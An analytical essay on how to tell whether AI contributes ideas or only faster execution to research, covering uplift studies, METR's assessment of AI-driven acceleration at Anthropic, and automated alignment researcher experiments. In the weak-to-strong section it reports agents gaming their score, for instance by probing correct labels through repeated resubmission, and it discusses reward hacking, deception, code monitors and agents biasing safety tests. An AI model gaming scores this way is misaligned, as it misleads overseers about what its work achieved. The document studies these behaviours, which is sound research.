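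A planted pattern would work better for ART. Researchers could insert artificial repeats beside other enzymes in a copy of the database, in arrangements that no one has described, and give the agents the same brief. If the agents regularly found and reported the repeats, that would show that Claude can make this kind of discovery without a leak. It would not prove that Claude found ART without one. Only records of the original run and the training data can show how Claude found ART.

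Finally, it helps to know how many suggestions people or programs discarded. A system deserves more credit for one good idea out of five than for one out of five thousand, particularly if an expert had to find the good one. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve paper is relatively informative because it reports how often the system succeeded as well as its best result. The team tried the system on more than 50 mathematical problems, and it matched the best known result in about three-quarters of them and beat it in about a fifth.

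A count of discards shows how much selecting someone had to do, but not how well they did it, as with the materials scientist's ten coatings. The count also matters less when a program can check each candidate easily and reliably, as it can for matrix multiplication. To find out how hard it was to pick ART, Anthropic could give its report and the other 18 to outside biologists who haven't heard of the discovery and ask which they would take to the lab. If most of them picked ART, the agents' report had made the choice easy. If their choices were scattered, Anthropic's scientists probably contributed more to the discovery than a single brief.

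## Do uplift studies measure faster execution or better ideas?

Most scientists use AI for parts of their own work rather than handing a whole project to a system like Robin or AlphaEvolve. Uplift is the difference AI access makes to how much, how fast or how well people work. Uplift studies estimate it by comparing people who have AI with similar people who don't, or the same people with and without it.

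The answer depends heavily on what the study counts. Suppose AI saves the materials scientist ten hours a week. If she spends them writing more code to analyse her flow tests, she will produce more code, but her paper won't come out sooner while she is still waiting for the technician. If she splits one set of results into two papers, her paper count doubles, but she has still found only one good filter. If the AI suggests a much better coating, she might make an important discovery without saving any time. Hours and lines of code mostly measure execution. Discoveries depend on both ideas and execution, so a rise in discoveries doesn't show which of the two AI improved.

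### What happened when programmers got AI

Software developers are the best-studied group. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks from projects they knew well, and the researchers randomly allowed or barred AI on each task. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20 percent, but the tasks took 19 percent longer with AI.

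That result is out of date, because the developers were using models like Claude 3.5 Sonnet. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) draws on newer data, which suggest that AI does speed developers up. Developers who returned from the first trial took an estimated 18 percent less time with AI, and new recruits took 4 percent less, though both confidence intervals include zero. METR thinks the real gains are probably larger, because many developers held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and AI likely helps most with those tasks. Tasks are also hard to time when a developer has several agents working on different things at once. Both problems get worse as AI gets more useful, which makes this kind of trial less reliable.

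The mistaken estimates from 2025 still matter because many newer uplift figures rely on people's own estimates of how much time they save. The developers in the trial listed their tasks before they knew which ones would allow AI, so AI couldn't affect what they chose to work on. The trial was therefore a fairly clean test of execution, but it would have missed any improvement in the choice of tasks.

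Studies inside companies count output instead of time. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests (proposed code changes) per developer did double, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise, so the extra changes were probably not junk. But developers under such an order can split their work into smaller changes, and a change that the firm keeps may still be unnecessary.

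MIT Sloan (2026) reports in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, and that downloads did not rise to match. The gains shrank as the measures got closer to what users want. If AI had mainly given developers better ideas for software, one would expect downloads to rise faster than code.

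### The bottleneck formula

The drop from 180 to 30 percent is less surprising once we consider the work that AI doesn't speed up. Suppose a project takes one unit of time without AI. A share *f* of that time goes on work that AI makes *s* times faster, so this part now takes *f*/*s*. The rest still takes 1 − *f*. Dividing the old total by the new one gives:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

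Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much faster a whole program runs when only part of it is sped up.

Suppose a project takes 100 days, with 70 days of coding and data analysis and 30 days of meetings, lab work and waiting. If AI makes the coding and analysis ten times faster, they take 7 days and the whole project takes 37, which is 2.7 times faster. Even if AI did the coding and analysis instantly, the project would still take 30 days, so it can't become more than about 3.3 times faster.

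The formula also shows that the next large gain would come from reducing the work AI doesn't help with, which takes 30 of the remaining 37 days. Halving that work would save 15 days, while doubling the AI's speed again would save 3.5.

Checking the AI's output lowers the gain further. In this example, AI saves 63 days. If the researchers spend a quarter of that time checking, the project takes almost 53 days, and the speed-up falls from 2.7 to 1.9.

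All this assumes that every project needs the two kinds of work in fixed proportions, but real teams change the proportions when one kind becomes faster. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, proposes a test for this change. If half of a team's work isn't coding, and that half is a strict bottleneck, then even instant coding can at most double the team's code output. A team whose output rises by more than that must be using code differently. Kwa argues from Anthropic's own figures for the second quarter of 2026 that coding agents alone make its individual researchers more than twice as productive, although others at METR disagree with his assumptions.

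Demirer and colleagues' figures also suggest that each release involves about twice as much coding as before, since activity rises by 180 percent and releases by 30 percent. Some of that code may be waste, and some may go into trying things out. An example published with Kwa's analysis describes a team that can test more product ideas because code is easier to produce, but about the same share of them turn out to be good. Such a team will make more discoveries without having better ideas.

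### How better ideas change the sum

A researcher's yearly output is roughly the number of projects finished multiplied by their average value. Better ideas raise the average value rather than the number of projects. The bottleneck formula limits how many projects get finished but not how valuable they are, because a good idea can take as long to test as a bad one.

Suppose a researcher finishes ten projects a year and one in ten succeeds. These are the effects of a 2.7-fold speed-up, of ideas that succeed twice as often, and of both together:

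| | Projects a year | Success rate | Successes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 10 | 10% | 1 |
| Faster execution | 27 | 10% | 2.7 |
| Better ideas | 10 | 20% | 2 |
| Both | 27 | 20% | 5.4 |

An uplift study that measured only hours per project would show no benefit in the third row. One that measured only successes would show a benefit in every row with AI, but not what caused it. To tell the rows apart, a study has to count failed projects too, and few companies or scientists record those.

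Even the success rate can be a misleading measure of idea quality. When tests take less time, it makes sense to try long shots that weren't worth a month of work before. The success rate then falls even though the ideas haven't got worse, and a few of the long shots may be worth more than all the safe projects. Faster execution can also improve later ideas by giving people results to learn from, as it did in the table-to-text project. In a careful study, independent judges would therefore rate how valuable the successes were without knowing which ones involved AI.

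### What scientists report

For scientists, the most detailed recent evidence is *AI in Science: Early Insights*, a September 2026 report by Codreanu and colleagues at Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. They surveyed 637 researchers in the US and UK and analysed 15 million conversations with Google's Gemini. *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026) reports that the surveyed researchers said AI saved them about seven hours a week. In a 40-hour week, that is equivalent to working 1.2 times as fast, if all the saved time goes back into research.

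Some of the time that AI saves goes to checking its output. The journalist Peter Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that 89 percent of those who save time with AI spend more than a tenth of the saving on checking, and 46 percent spend more than a quarter. Checking a proof or a piece of code can be quick, but checking a prediction in biology may mean running the experiment, in which case checking the AI's output is the same work as doing the research.

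About 44 percent of the scientists said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research over the past two years, and 41 percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. Nearly a quarter named physical experiments or data collection as the constraint, as did about a third of those in the physical sciences and engineering.

AI is probably supplying some of the ideas in the backlog, but the backlog doesn't prove it. A backlog grows whenever hypotheses arrive faster than anyone tests them, whether they are good or bad. Codreanu told Gamble that the study did not look at the quality of the hypotheses, though many seemed worth considering. The reported figure also doesn't show who thought of them. A scientist who reads twice as many papers with AI's help may come up with more ideas of their own.

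Whether a longer list helps depends on how well the scientist can choose from it. Imagine a lab that can test ten ideas a year and has 20 to choose from. AI then raises the number to 40, with the same average quality and the same spread. If the lab could rank ideas perfectly, the average idea it tested would go from about 0.8 to 1.3 standard deviations above the mean. If its rankings had a correlation of only 0.3 with the ideas' true value, the improvement would be from about 0.24 to 0.38. A lab that picked at random would gain nothing. (No AI judge's ratings in Bao and colleagues' survey had a correlation above 0.35 with the scientists' own, so 0.3 is not an absurdly low figure for a judge.)

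Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), based on conversations with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, treats how to validate AI-generated ideas as the biggest question facing policymakers and science funders. That is surely right for fields like drug discovery. In computational fields, an agent can often run the test itself, and computing power or good data is more likely to be scarce.

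Most survey respondents said AI had made research in their fields broader and more ambitious, but about half said it encouraged safer projects in their own work. If they are right about their own work, AI may be increasing the number of projects while lowering their average value. These answers are impressions, and Hall notes that the researchers recruited respondents through online panels, which may have attracted keen AI users. More than three-quarters of the scientists used AI frequently or intensively.

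The meaning of an uplift figure also depends on what people use AI for. In January, Axios' *OpenAI wants to be a scientific research partner* (2026) summarised an OpenAI report on scientists and engineers who use ChatGPT. The most common use was writing and communication, and the least common was analysis and calculation. An hour saved on a grant application is a real saving, but we learn very little from it about AI's part in the science. These habits may well have changed since, because the models have become much better at mathematics.

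Counts of papers cover far more people than any survey. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024) covers 41.3 million papers, most of them from before chatbots existed. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received almost five times as many citations. Across science, the range of topics shrank by about 5 percent. Productive scientists may adopt new tools sooner, so AI may not have caused the whole difference in output. The range of topics may have narrowed because AI suggests similar ideas to everyone, or because it pulls people towards topics with plenty of data, where it can do the execution.

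### The materials-discovery study that MIT disowned

*Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (2024), by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then an economics doctoral student at MIT, appeared to answer this question. It described a large company that had given an AI tool for proposing new materials to 1,018 scientists, one randomly chosen group at a time. The scientists with the tool supposedly discovered 44 percent more materials and filed 39 percent more patents.

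The paper also claimed that this happened because AI took over 57 percent of the work of generating ideas, which left scientists more time to judge the AI's candidates. It reported that the best scientists nearly doubled their output because they could tell which candidates were promising, while the weakest third gained little and wasted time testing bad ones. In this account, how useful the AI's ideas were depended on the scientists' judgment. Leading economists praised the paper, and newspapers covered it widely.

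In May 2025 MIT announced that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" and asked for the paper to be withdrawn from the public archive that hosted it. The university did not publish details, citing student privacy law. The paper's figures are therefore not reliable evidence, even the ones that sound plausible.

The episode should make us more careful with this kind of evidence. The company was anonymous and the data were private, so readers couldn't check that the experiment had taken place. The findings also separated idea generation from judgment unusually neatly. Real data on research projects rarely allow this, because hardly any company records which ideas its scientists considered and rejected. And many people already believed the conclusion. The paper provides no evidence that judgment becomes more valuable when ideas are easy to generate, though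 the claim may still be true, and the arithmetic of the backlog supports it.

### What the AI companies report about their own research

AI companies have the strongest reasons to measure uplift and the best data for it. They also have reasons to present the results in a particular way, and outsiders can check very little of them.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026. Its *System Card* (2026) states that the model is far from able to replace the company's research scientists and engineers, and that Anthropic's internal measures show no sustained AI-driven doubling in the pace of development.

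METR (2026) evaluated Opus 5.5 before its release and asked whether using the model would dramatically accelerate Anthropic's AI research, and whether AI had already dramatically accelerated that research while Anthropic was developing the model. Separating these questions is useful because a company can have a very capable model and not yet have gained much from it.

METR had access to Opus 5.5 for ten working days and tested it on five tasks. One was a low-budget version of the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The speedrun rewards a mixture of small ideas, tuning and good code. Another task tested conceptual reasoning with a collection of arguments that people had rated. Unlike a speedrun entry, an argument has no score to improve. METR did the work unpaid and drafted the summary, which Anthropic could review and edit. Anthropic describes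 the outside testing as consistent with its own conclusion.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on eleven weeks inside the company, about fifteen staff interviews and access to internal data. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true speedup were 1.3x or 3x.

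Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's scores on an index combining many benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other reasonable analyses gave between 1.1 and 2.9, and including every developer's models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 percent.

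This doesn't flatly contradict the system card, since 1.9 is close to 2 and the estimates are rough. In a companion document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

The index measures how good the models are, so it can't show whether AI sped up the research by writing code or by having ideas. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes the best clue from the assessment. METR's understanding is that AI can't yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training a model, though Anthropic's researchers described signs that this might change soon. That suggests AI did a great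 deal of work under human direction. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and some of what it redacted might bear on this question.

If overall progress has doubled, individual researchers must have gained more than that. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) works out how much more. Cotra is at METR but did not work on the assessment or see its redacted parts.

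1. A model's capabilities depend on the computing power used to train it and on the quality of the algorithms. If only the algorithms are improving faster, they have to improve about two to three times as fast to double overall progress.
2. Finding better algorithms takes researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally and that progress is proportional to the square root of their product. With no extra computing power, labour must then rise by the square of 2 to 3, or 4 to 9 times.
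3. Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, so the labour needed to keep up the pace keeps rising. Cotra's guess for today is about 10 times.

Cotra's model allows larger speedups than the bottleneck formula. If experiments took up half the time and nothing could speed them up, the formula would cap the overall speedup at twofold. In Cotra's model, enough labour can always make up for scarce computing power, but with rapidly diminishing returns. Making progress ten times as fast would take a hundred times as much labour.

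Neither calculation separates labour from ideas, and separating them changes the answer considerably. In the middle of Cotra's range, algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast, which requires the product of labour and experimental computing power to be 6.25 times as large. If AI also helps Anthropic choose better experiments, so that the company learns 2.3 times as much from each hour of chip time (Opus 5.5's compute multiplier on *TasteVal*), labour has to rise by a factor of only 2.7. The same doubling of progress could therefore come from researchers who do everything six times as fast, or from researchers who work less than three times as fast on better-chosen experiments.

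Cotra notes that staff at Anthropic informally report an uplift of about 12 times, which is close to the calculated 10. That agreement is weak support, because developers in the 2025 trial got even the direction of the effect wrong. In May, METR (2026) made a similar complaint about a staff survey cited in Anthropic's February risk report, saying that the sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no".

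Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October that it had seen no significant speed-up in its AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal index of capability had risen steadily, and about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer them or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, had scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

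The bottleneck formula shows how both halves of that report can be true. If coding took 20 percent of the time needed to improve a model, and AI did all of it instantly, progress would be only 1.25 times as fast, and a gain that small would be hard to see in a noisy index. Anthropic may have removed more of its other bottlenecks, or the two companies' indexes may respond differently to the same progress. Google's position is also somewhat uncertain. The News International reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the company's recent gains in an interview published on 29 November.

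The evidence from the companies is more consistent about the largest ideas. METR found that no lab relied on agents to set its research agenda. People still chose which problems to work on, so any uplift the labs had gained came from the methods, the choice of experiments and, above all, the execution.

It is easier to study how much humans and agents each contributed when the work is public. In April, METR sorted these contributions for the NanoGPT speedrun, where outsiders can follow the improvements. A company could do the same with its own training code by recording, for each change that improved a model, who suggested it, who chose to test it and who wrote it.

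## Have automated alignment researchers contributed ideas or labour?

An automated alignment researcher (AAR) is an AI agent that proposes and tests methods for making other models safer. In 2026 Anthropic published two experiments in which such agents scored higher than human researchers. In both, people set the problem and the measure of success, and the agents thought of, coded and ran the methods. The scores alone don't show whether the agents did better because they had better ideas or because they could try many more of them.

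### A weak teacher and a strong student

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave agents a problem that stands in for people supervising AI systems smarter than themselves. A small language model, the teacher, labels which of two chat answers is better and makes many mistakes. A larger model, the student, has to learn the task from those labels. The score is the share of the student's potential that the training brings out:

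performance gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) ÷ (score of a student trained on correct labels − teacher's score)

Suppose the teacher is right 60 percent of the time, and a student trained on correct labels would be right 80 percent of the time. A student that reaches 75 percent with the teacher's labels has recovered 15 of the 20 percentage points, or 0.75 of the gap.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and recovered 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 0.97 within five days, working a combined 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000.

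This comparison didn't test human ideas against AI ideas, because the two researchers were adjusting other people's methods while the agents could invent whatever they liked. The agents also worked more than twice as many hours as the researchers could have worked without sleeping. They could submit predictions for scoring as often as they wanted, so some of the 0.97 is probably luck. Nobody has tested the suggestion in the forum post *takes on automating alignment* that people would have beaten the agents if they had run as many experiments, though it may be right.

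Besides supplying the problem and the score, people chose the models and the data, removed patterns that would have given answers away, and provided code for their own baselines. They also gave each agent a different starting direction. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), one direction was to use interpretability tools, which examine a model's inner workings, and another was to reweight the training data. In *Import AI 454*, Clark quotes the researchers describing these directions as "very ambiguous and short".

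Those few words of direction apparently mattered a lot. A second team of nine agents, which didn't get them, soon settled on similar ideas and recovered less than 0.69, a little under three times the human baseline. The gap between the two teams was at least 0.28, more than the researchers' whole baseline, but with only one team of each kind, chance could account for part of it.

Clark says the only meaningful role humans played was proposing directions. But humans also designed the test, and it's not clear that the directions had to come from a person. Nobody reports having asked Claude for nine vague directions. In the closest experiment, Claude wrote a large pool of specific ideas in advance. This worked much worse, partly because the ideas were too similar and partly because many that sounded principled failed in practice.

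The agents also found ways to score well without solving the problem. On mathematics questions, one noticed that the most common answer was usually right and told the student to pick it, which made the teacher irrelevant. On coding questions, agents ran the code to see whether it worked. They also worked out correct labels by changing a single answer, resubmitting, and seeing whether the score went up. Anthropic disqualified the entries it caught.

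The tricks were useless as alignment research, but the researchers who designed the test had predicted none of them, and the agents found some by noticing things in the data. In that narrow sense, the tricks are evidence that the agents can come up with ideas as well as execute them.

The best method also worked on other tasks after some retuning, recovering 0.94 of the gap in mathematics and 0.47 in coding, about double the human baseline for coding. The second-best recovered 0.75 in mathematics but made coding performance worse. When the researchers tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training systems, the gain was 0.5 points, too small to distinguish from noise. Wen and colleagues identify this method as one that had scored 0.78, although Anthropic describes it as the agents' most effective. The higher-scoring methods remain untested at that scale.

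Wen and colleagues suspect they didn't draw out the larger model's preferences well enough for the method to use. They also say the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of particular models and datasets. The failure doesn't change who had the idea, but it makes the idea less valuable than a score of 0.78 suggests.

### Ten alignment failures

Chen, Wen and Kirchner published a broader study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, in August 2026. Anthropic also published it under a stronger title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The study covers ten kinds of bad behaviour that public benchmarks already measure, including deception, jailbreaks, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) and reward hacking (exploiting a measure of the goal instead of doing what the user wants).

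Chen and colleagues chose failures that had benchmarks partly for safety. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that where people can't easily check automated research, it may contain systematic errors that nobody notices.

The agents tackled one failure at a time:

1. Four agents survey the literature and write a shared guide to existing methods.
2. Five more agents, running Claude Opus 4.8, work in parallel. Each reads the guide and the results so far, searches the web, ranks a few candidate methods and describes its favourite in a short paper.
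3. An AI monitor reads the code and rejects any method that uses benchmark data or copies a stronger model's answers. Another monitor checks that the code matches the paper.
4. The agent trains a small model for about 30 minutes on one chip.
5. A separate program scores the model and posts the result for all five agents to see. The agents then start again, for up to 48 hours.

The agent can't change its short paper after seeing the result, so the paper is a useful record of the agent's ideas and what it intended before anyone knew whether they would work.

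A method's score is the share of the gap between the untrained model and perfect behaviour that it closes. The score is the geometric mean of results on three to five benchmarks, so a method that fails to improve on even one of them scores zero. The best methods closed 26 percent of the gap for sycophancy and 96 percent for reward hacking, with the other failures in between. The top method for each failure also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

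Chen and colleagues rejected methods that clearly damaged general knowledge, mathematics or instruction-following. But the check was loose, because a method usually failed only if a score dropped by more than about 11 to 13 points. All ten reported methods made instruction-following worse, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points.

People also made an important contribution by choosing the benchmarks. When agents worked on only one benchmark for prompt injection (following instructions hidden in material the model is reading), their method closed 70.9 percent of the gap on it. The same method closed 2.0 percent of the gap on one related benchmark and made the model worse on another (−11.9 percent).

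In a final experiment, the agents worked on a much stronger model. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that hadn't yet had most of its alignment training. After 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the agent had closed 65 percent of the safety gap, compared with 72 percent for the released model. This result is more encouraging than the earlier failure on Sonnet 4. However, the agent was optimising for the same audit used to measure its success, and Anthropic's normal training has to achieve many things the audit doesn't cover.

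### How the human ideas did

For comparison, Chen and colleagues recruited 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in technical AI safety, each of whom had published on at least one of the ten failures. The researchers wrote 30 ideas covering seven of the failures and had up to eight hours for each. They could use AI to find papers and write up the idea, but the concept had to be their own. Chen and colleagues then implemented every idea, trained the model three times with different random seeds and scored it. The researchers couldn't revise their ideas.

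The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after 6.4 hours on average. On three of the seven, no human idea that passed the capability check scored above zero.

Anthropic's example of the result is deception, where the agents closed 85 percent of the gap and the human researchers closed 20 percent. But the agents' figure averages their best methods from several runs, while the human figure averages all six human ideas. When Anthropic compares the best from each group, the agents' method is 20 percent ahead, a much smaller lead.

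Even that comparison is uneven, because the two sides worked under such different conditions:

| | One human idea | One team of agents |
|---|---|---|
| Methods scored | 1 | Roughly 150 |
| Feedback | None | A score after every attempt |
| Time | Up to 8 hours | Up to 48 hours for each of five agents |
| Cost of the thinking | Up to $1,200 | Up to about $960 |

The costs use the study's rates of $150 an hour for a researcher and $4 an hour for an agent, and exclude the chips. At these prices, a lab that only wants a good method should prefer the agents. But comparing the best of 150 attempts with a single attempt favours the agents, and Chen and colleagues say that this isn't a direct comparison.

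The time the agents needed is more informative. On jailbreaks, the best of seven human ideas closed only 10 percent of the gap, but five agents working in parallel took 14.5 hours to beat it and eventually reached 67 percent. That looks more like a productive search than better initial ideas. But on reward hacking, the agents were ahead almost immediately.

### When agents started from human ideas

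Chen and colleagues also gave the human ideas to the agents, launching 30 new runs that each started from one human idea and 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. In the runs with human ideas, they told the agents to implement the idea faithfully first and then improve it. The agents could switch to another approach if it clearly did better after they had given the human idea a fair trial. Each human idea now had the same number of attempts, the same feedback and the same time as an AI idea, and the two kinds of run reached similar scores.

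Chen and colleagues suggest that current AARs may not need guidance from experienced researchers. That is a reasonable conclusion about this kind of guidance on problems with a score, but their results are much weaker evidence that the agents are as good as people at having ideas.

One difficulty is that the starting point may hardly matter after 150 scored attempts. If the materials scientist's technician could make and test 150 coatings, adjusting each one based on the last, the first recipe would probably have little effect on the best one. A separate test on jailbreaks fits this explanation. Chen and colleagues ran seven teams without a human idea, seven in which all five agents shared one, and seven in which each agent started from a different one. The teams with five ideas explored more widely at first, but that advantage disappeared within about 20 methods. In the second half of the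 runs, all three kinds of team mostly tried variations on one type of method. The teams without human ideas finished ahead, but by less than the margin of error.

The human ideas may also have added little to what the agents already knew. Both the agents and the researchers knew the published literature, and on deception they came up with nearly the same method. The best human idea and the agents' best method both train a model to answer under pressure as it would answer a plain question. The agents deserve some credit for finding this method without the expert's proposal, but giving them the proposal can't improve a search that would have found the same method anyway.

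The ideas also varied in quality, and the runs used all 30, including those that had scored zero. A lab that wanted human guidance would presumably start from the best ones. The agents did just as well after a bad start, which suggests that they are good at recognising when an approach isn't working, at least when every attempt gets a score. That skill is part of selection and interpretation rather than conception.

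A written proposal also captures only part of what a researcher can contribute. In the table-to-text project, the central idea came from someone who had read the output of a failed run. The 28 researchers couldn't do this because they wrote their proposals before any experiment and took no further part in the project. The test therefore measures how much an expert's first idea helps an agent that can search for two days, but not what the expert would add after seeing the agent's results.

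The result seems to conflict with the weak-to-strong study, where starting directions helped considerably. Directions may have helped the earlier agents more because those agents had no shared guide to the literature and so were more likely to converge on a few familiar ideas. The directions were also vague, which left the agents free to develop them, whereas the later teams started from a detailed proposal. And in the later study, teams that explored more widely didn't score higher. Since the two studies also used different models and tasks, we can't tell which of these differences mattered.

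A fairer test of the ideas alone would implement the agents' first proposals, made before they had seen any scores, alongside the 30 human ideas. To compare the whole search more fairly, the human researchers could direct the same coding agents for the same number of attempts, much as *TasteVal* had its experts do.

### Were the winning methods new?

Some of the winning methods are described in enough detail to classify. The table uses *TasteVal*'s classes, but groups composed and modified methods as "combined" and labels invented ones "new". Neither study sorts its methods this way, so the last column is a judgement based on the published descriptions.

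| Problem and score | What the method does | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Weak-to-strong, 0.93 | Looks inside the student for signs of the right answer, favours labels that agree, then adjusts the student until the order of the two answers no longer affects its choice | Combined |
| Weak-to-strong, 0.78 | Estimates how likely each label is to be wrong, corrects the labels, retrains and repeats | Combined |
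| Weak-to-strong, 0.75 | Keeps the half of the examples whose labels best fit the student's own sense of which texts are similar | Combined, perhaps new |
| Weak-to-strong, 0.68 | Trains on the teacher's most confident labels first, then on all of them more gently | Tuned |
| Weak-to-strong, 0.62 | Measures how much the student learns from each example and trusts the least useful labels less | Combined, perhaps new |
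| Deception, 82% | Trains the model to keep its answer under pressure, using pairs of examples that differ only in whether a statement is true | Combined |
| Sycophancy, 26% | Steers the model's internal activity away from flattery, then trains it to imitate the steered version | Combined |

Wen and colleagues call the third method "alien", meaning that people might not have thought of it. Its individual measurements, such as checking whether similar examples have the same label, are standard, but using them together to choose training data may well be original. Wen and colleagues also report that many directions they had expected to fail worked when the agents tried them. A person choosing what to test might have ruled those directions out, so the agents' advantage here may have been that they could try them with little effort.

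In the ten-failure study, the agents relied heavily on published work. For sycophancy, 98 percent of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, a published technique. For power seeking, 95 percent used preference optimisation, another established technique, which trains a model to favour the better of two answers. Removing the shared guide to the literature lowered the best sycophancy score from 29.4 to 20.7 percent when the agents had no internet access. Chen and colleagues treat this result as only suggestive because they ran each version once. If the effect is real, human ideas helped the agents even in runs that didn't start from a human proposal.

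The agents produced more original methods when required to. AI judges rated how surprising each method was on a scale from 1 to 100. The winning methods for sycophancy and power seeking scored 39 and 42, about the same as the human ideas at 36 and 41. Chen and colleagues then repeated the search with a rule that rejected any method scoring 60 or less, and the new winners scored 64 and 66. These did at least as well on the benchmarks as the earlier winners. In simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, the new method for power seeking was much safer than the old one, but the new method for sycophancy was worse.

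The agents contributed ideas for methods, usually by adapting or combining published techniques, and then did a great deal of work to find out which ideas helped. Most of the winning methods involve more than tuning, but none clearly introduces a new kind of mechanism.

### Predicting the rest of a safety paper

Both of Anthropic's studies gave the agents a score to improve, but much of alignment research consists of deciding which experiments would make a claim convincing. A smaller 2026 study tested whether models could do this by hiding parts of four recent safety papers. Seven models received each paper's main finding and proposed up to 64 follow-up experiments. Claude Opus 4.8 then judged whether any of the proposals matched the experiments the researchers had run.

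The results depended more on the paper than on the model. Between them, the models found all eight hidden experiments in one paper, ten of twelve in another and seven of nine in a third, but only two of seven in the fourth. Newer models weren't consistently better. Claude Sonnet 4.6 matched or beat the more capable Fable 5 on all four papers.

The hardest paper was about models that behave well in ordinary tests but misbehave when a prompt resembles their harmful training data. Every model missed the same five experiments, which connect this behaviour to inoculation prompting, a technique of requesting bad behaviour during training so that the model is less likely to show it later. Even when the researchers revealed one of the five, the models rarely found any of the others. The connection to inoculation prompting required an idea from a different line of research, while most of the experiments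 the models found were natural extensions of the main result.

The study's check for memorisation was unreliable. It flagged two models as having memorised one of the papers, but a reader pointed out that one of those models, Claude Haiku 4.5, had come out two months before the paper. The researchers acknowledged reporting the wrong training dates and ran another check, asking the models to name each paper's authors from its title. No model could name any author of the flagged paper. The reader didn't think any model had memorised the papers, and was more worried about the small sample and whether the prompts had brought out the models' best work.

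Four papers, with four attempts per model at each setting, are too few to rank the models. As in *IdeaTaste*, a good proposal counts as a miss if it isn't in the published work. The allowance of 64 proposals is also generous. On the paper where GPT-5.5 did best, it found an average of 8.8 of the 12 hidden experiments, but a researcher would still have had to pick them out of the list or run all 64.

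## What would each kind of contribution mean for automated alignment research?

Anthropic's agents worked on problems that people had chosen and could score. Much of alignment research isn't like that. For example, someone has to decide which dangers to study, and whether the evidence about a new model is good enough to justify releasing the model. How much of this work AI can safely take over depends on what people can still check.

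Suppose a lab finds that its model sometimes tells users it has finished a task when it hasn't. The safety team could ask an AI agent only to code a fix, or it could hand over the whole project, including the decision whether false reports are worth studying.

### AI executes people's ideas

In the least ambitious arrangement, a researcher comes up with the idea of training the model on examples of admitting failure. The agent writes the code, trains the model and counts its false reports before and after training.

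When AI contributes execution, coding and routine analysis get faster. Leike (2026), an alignment researcher at Anthropic, writes in *Alignment is not solved* that during 2025 Claude came to write almost all of the research code and read most of the transcripts. In an informal poll around November 2025, alignment managers were willing to give up 10 to 25 percent of their staff to keep their AI tools. If output is proportional to headcount, their answers imply they thought the tools made each person at least 1.1 to 1.3 times as productive. Models have improved a lot since the poll.

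The researcher must be able to check that the agent ran the intended experiment. This is easier than judging a new idea, but execution involves many small decisions. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute give the example of automated safety testing. The agent has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to build the test and how to interpret the results.

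Any of these decisions can introduce an error. If the agent writes mostly easy test tasks, the model will usually finish them and have nothing to lie about, so a useless fix will seem to work. An agent could bias a test this way through misalignment or carelessness, so the researcher needs to check the test tasks as well as the code.

### AI proposes and people select

Now suppose the agent suggests forty ways to reduce the false reports, and the team picks a few. The team saves the time it would have spent thinking of methods. Wen and colleagues say they spent far less time understanding and verifying their agents' solutions than they would have spent proposing them. They expect solutions to become harder to understand and verify if developers reward agents only for results, because the agents may then find methods that work but nobody understands.

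People still have to recognise a good proposal, and experienced safety researchers often disagree about which ones are good. Wen and colleagues suggest that variety may matter more than taste if it is practical to test all forty proposals.

AI proposals may also look better than they are. Developers train models partly on human approval, which removes the mistakes that people notice. Bowkis and colleagues argue that the remaining mistakes therefore tend to be the ones reviewers are least likely to catch.

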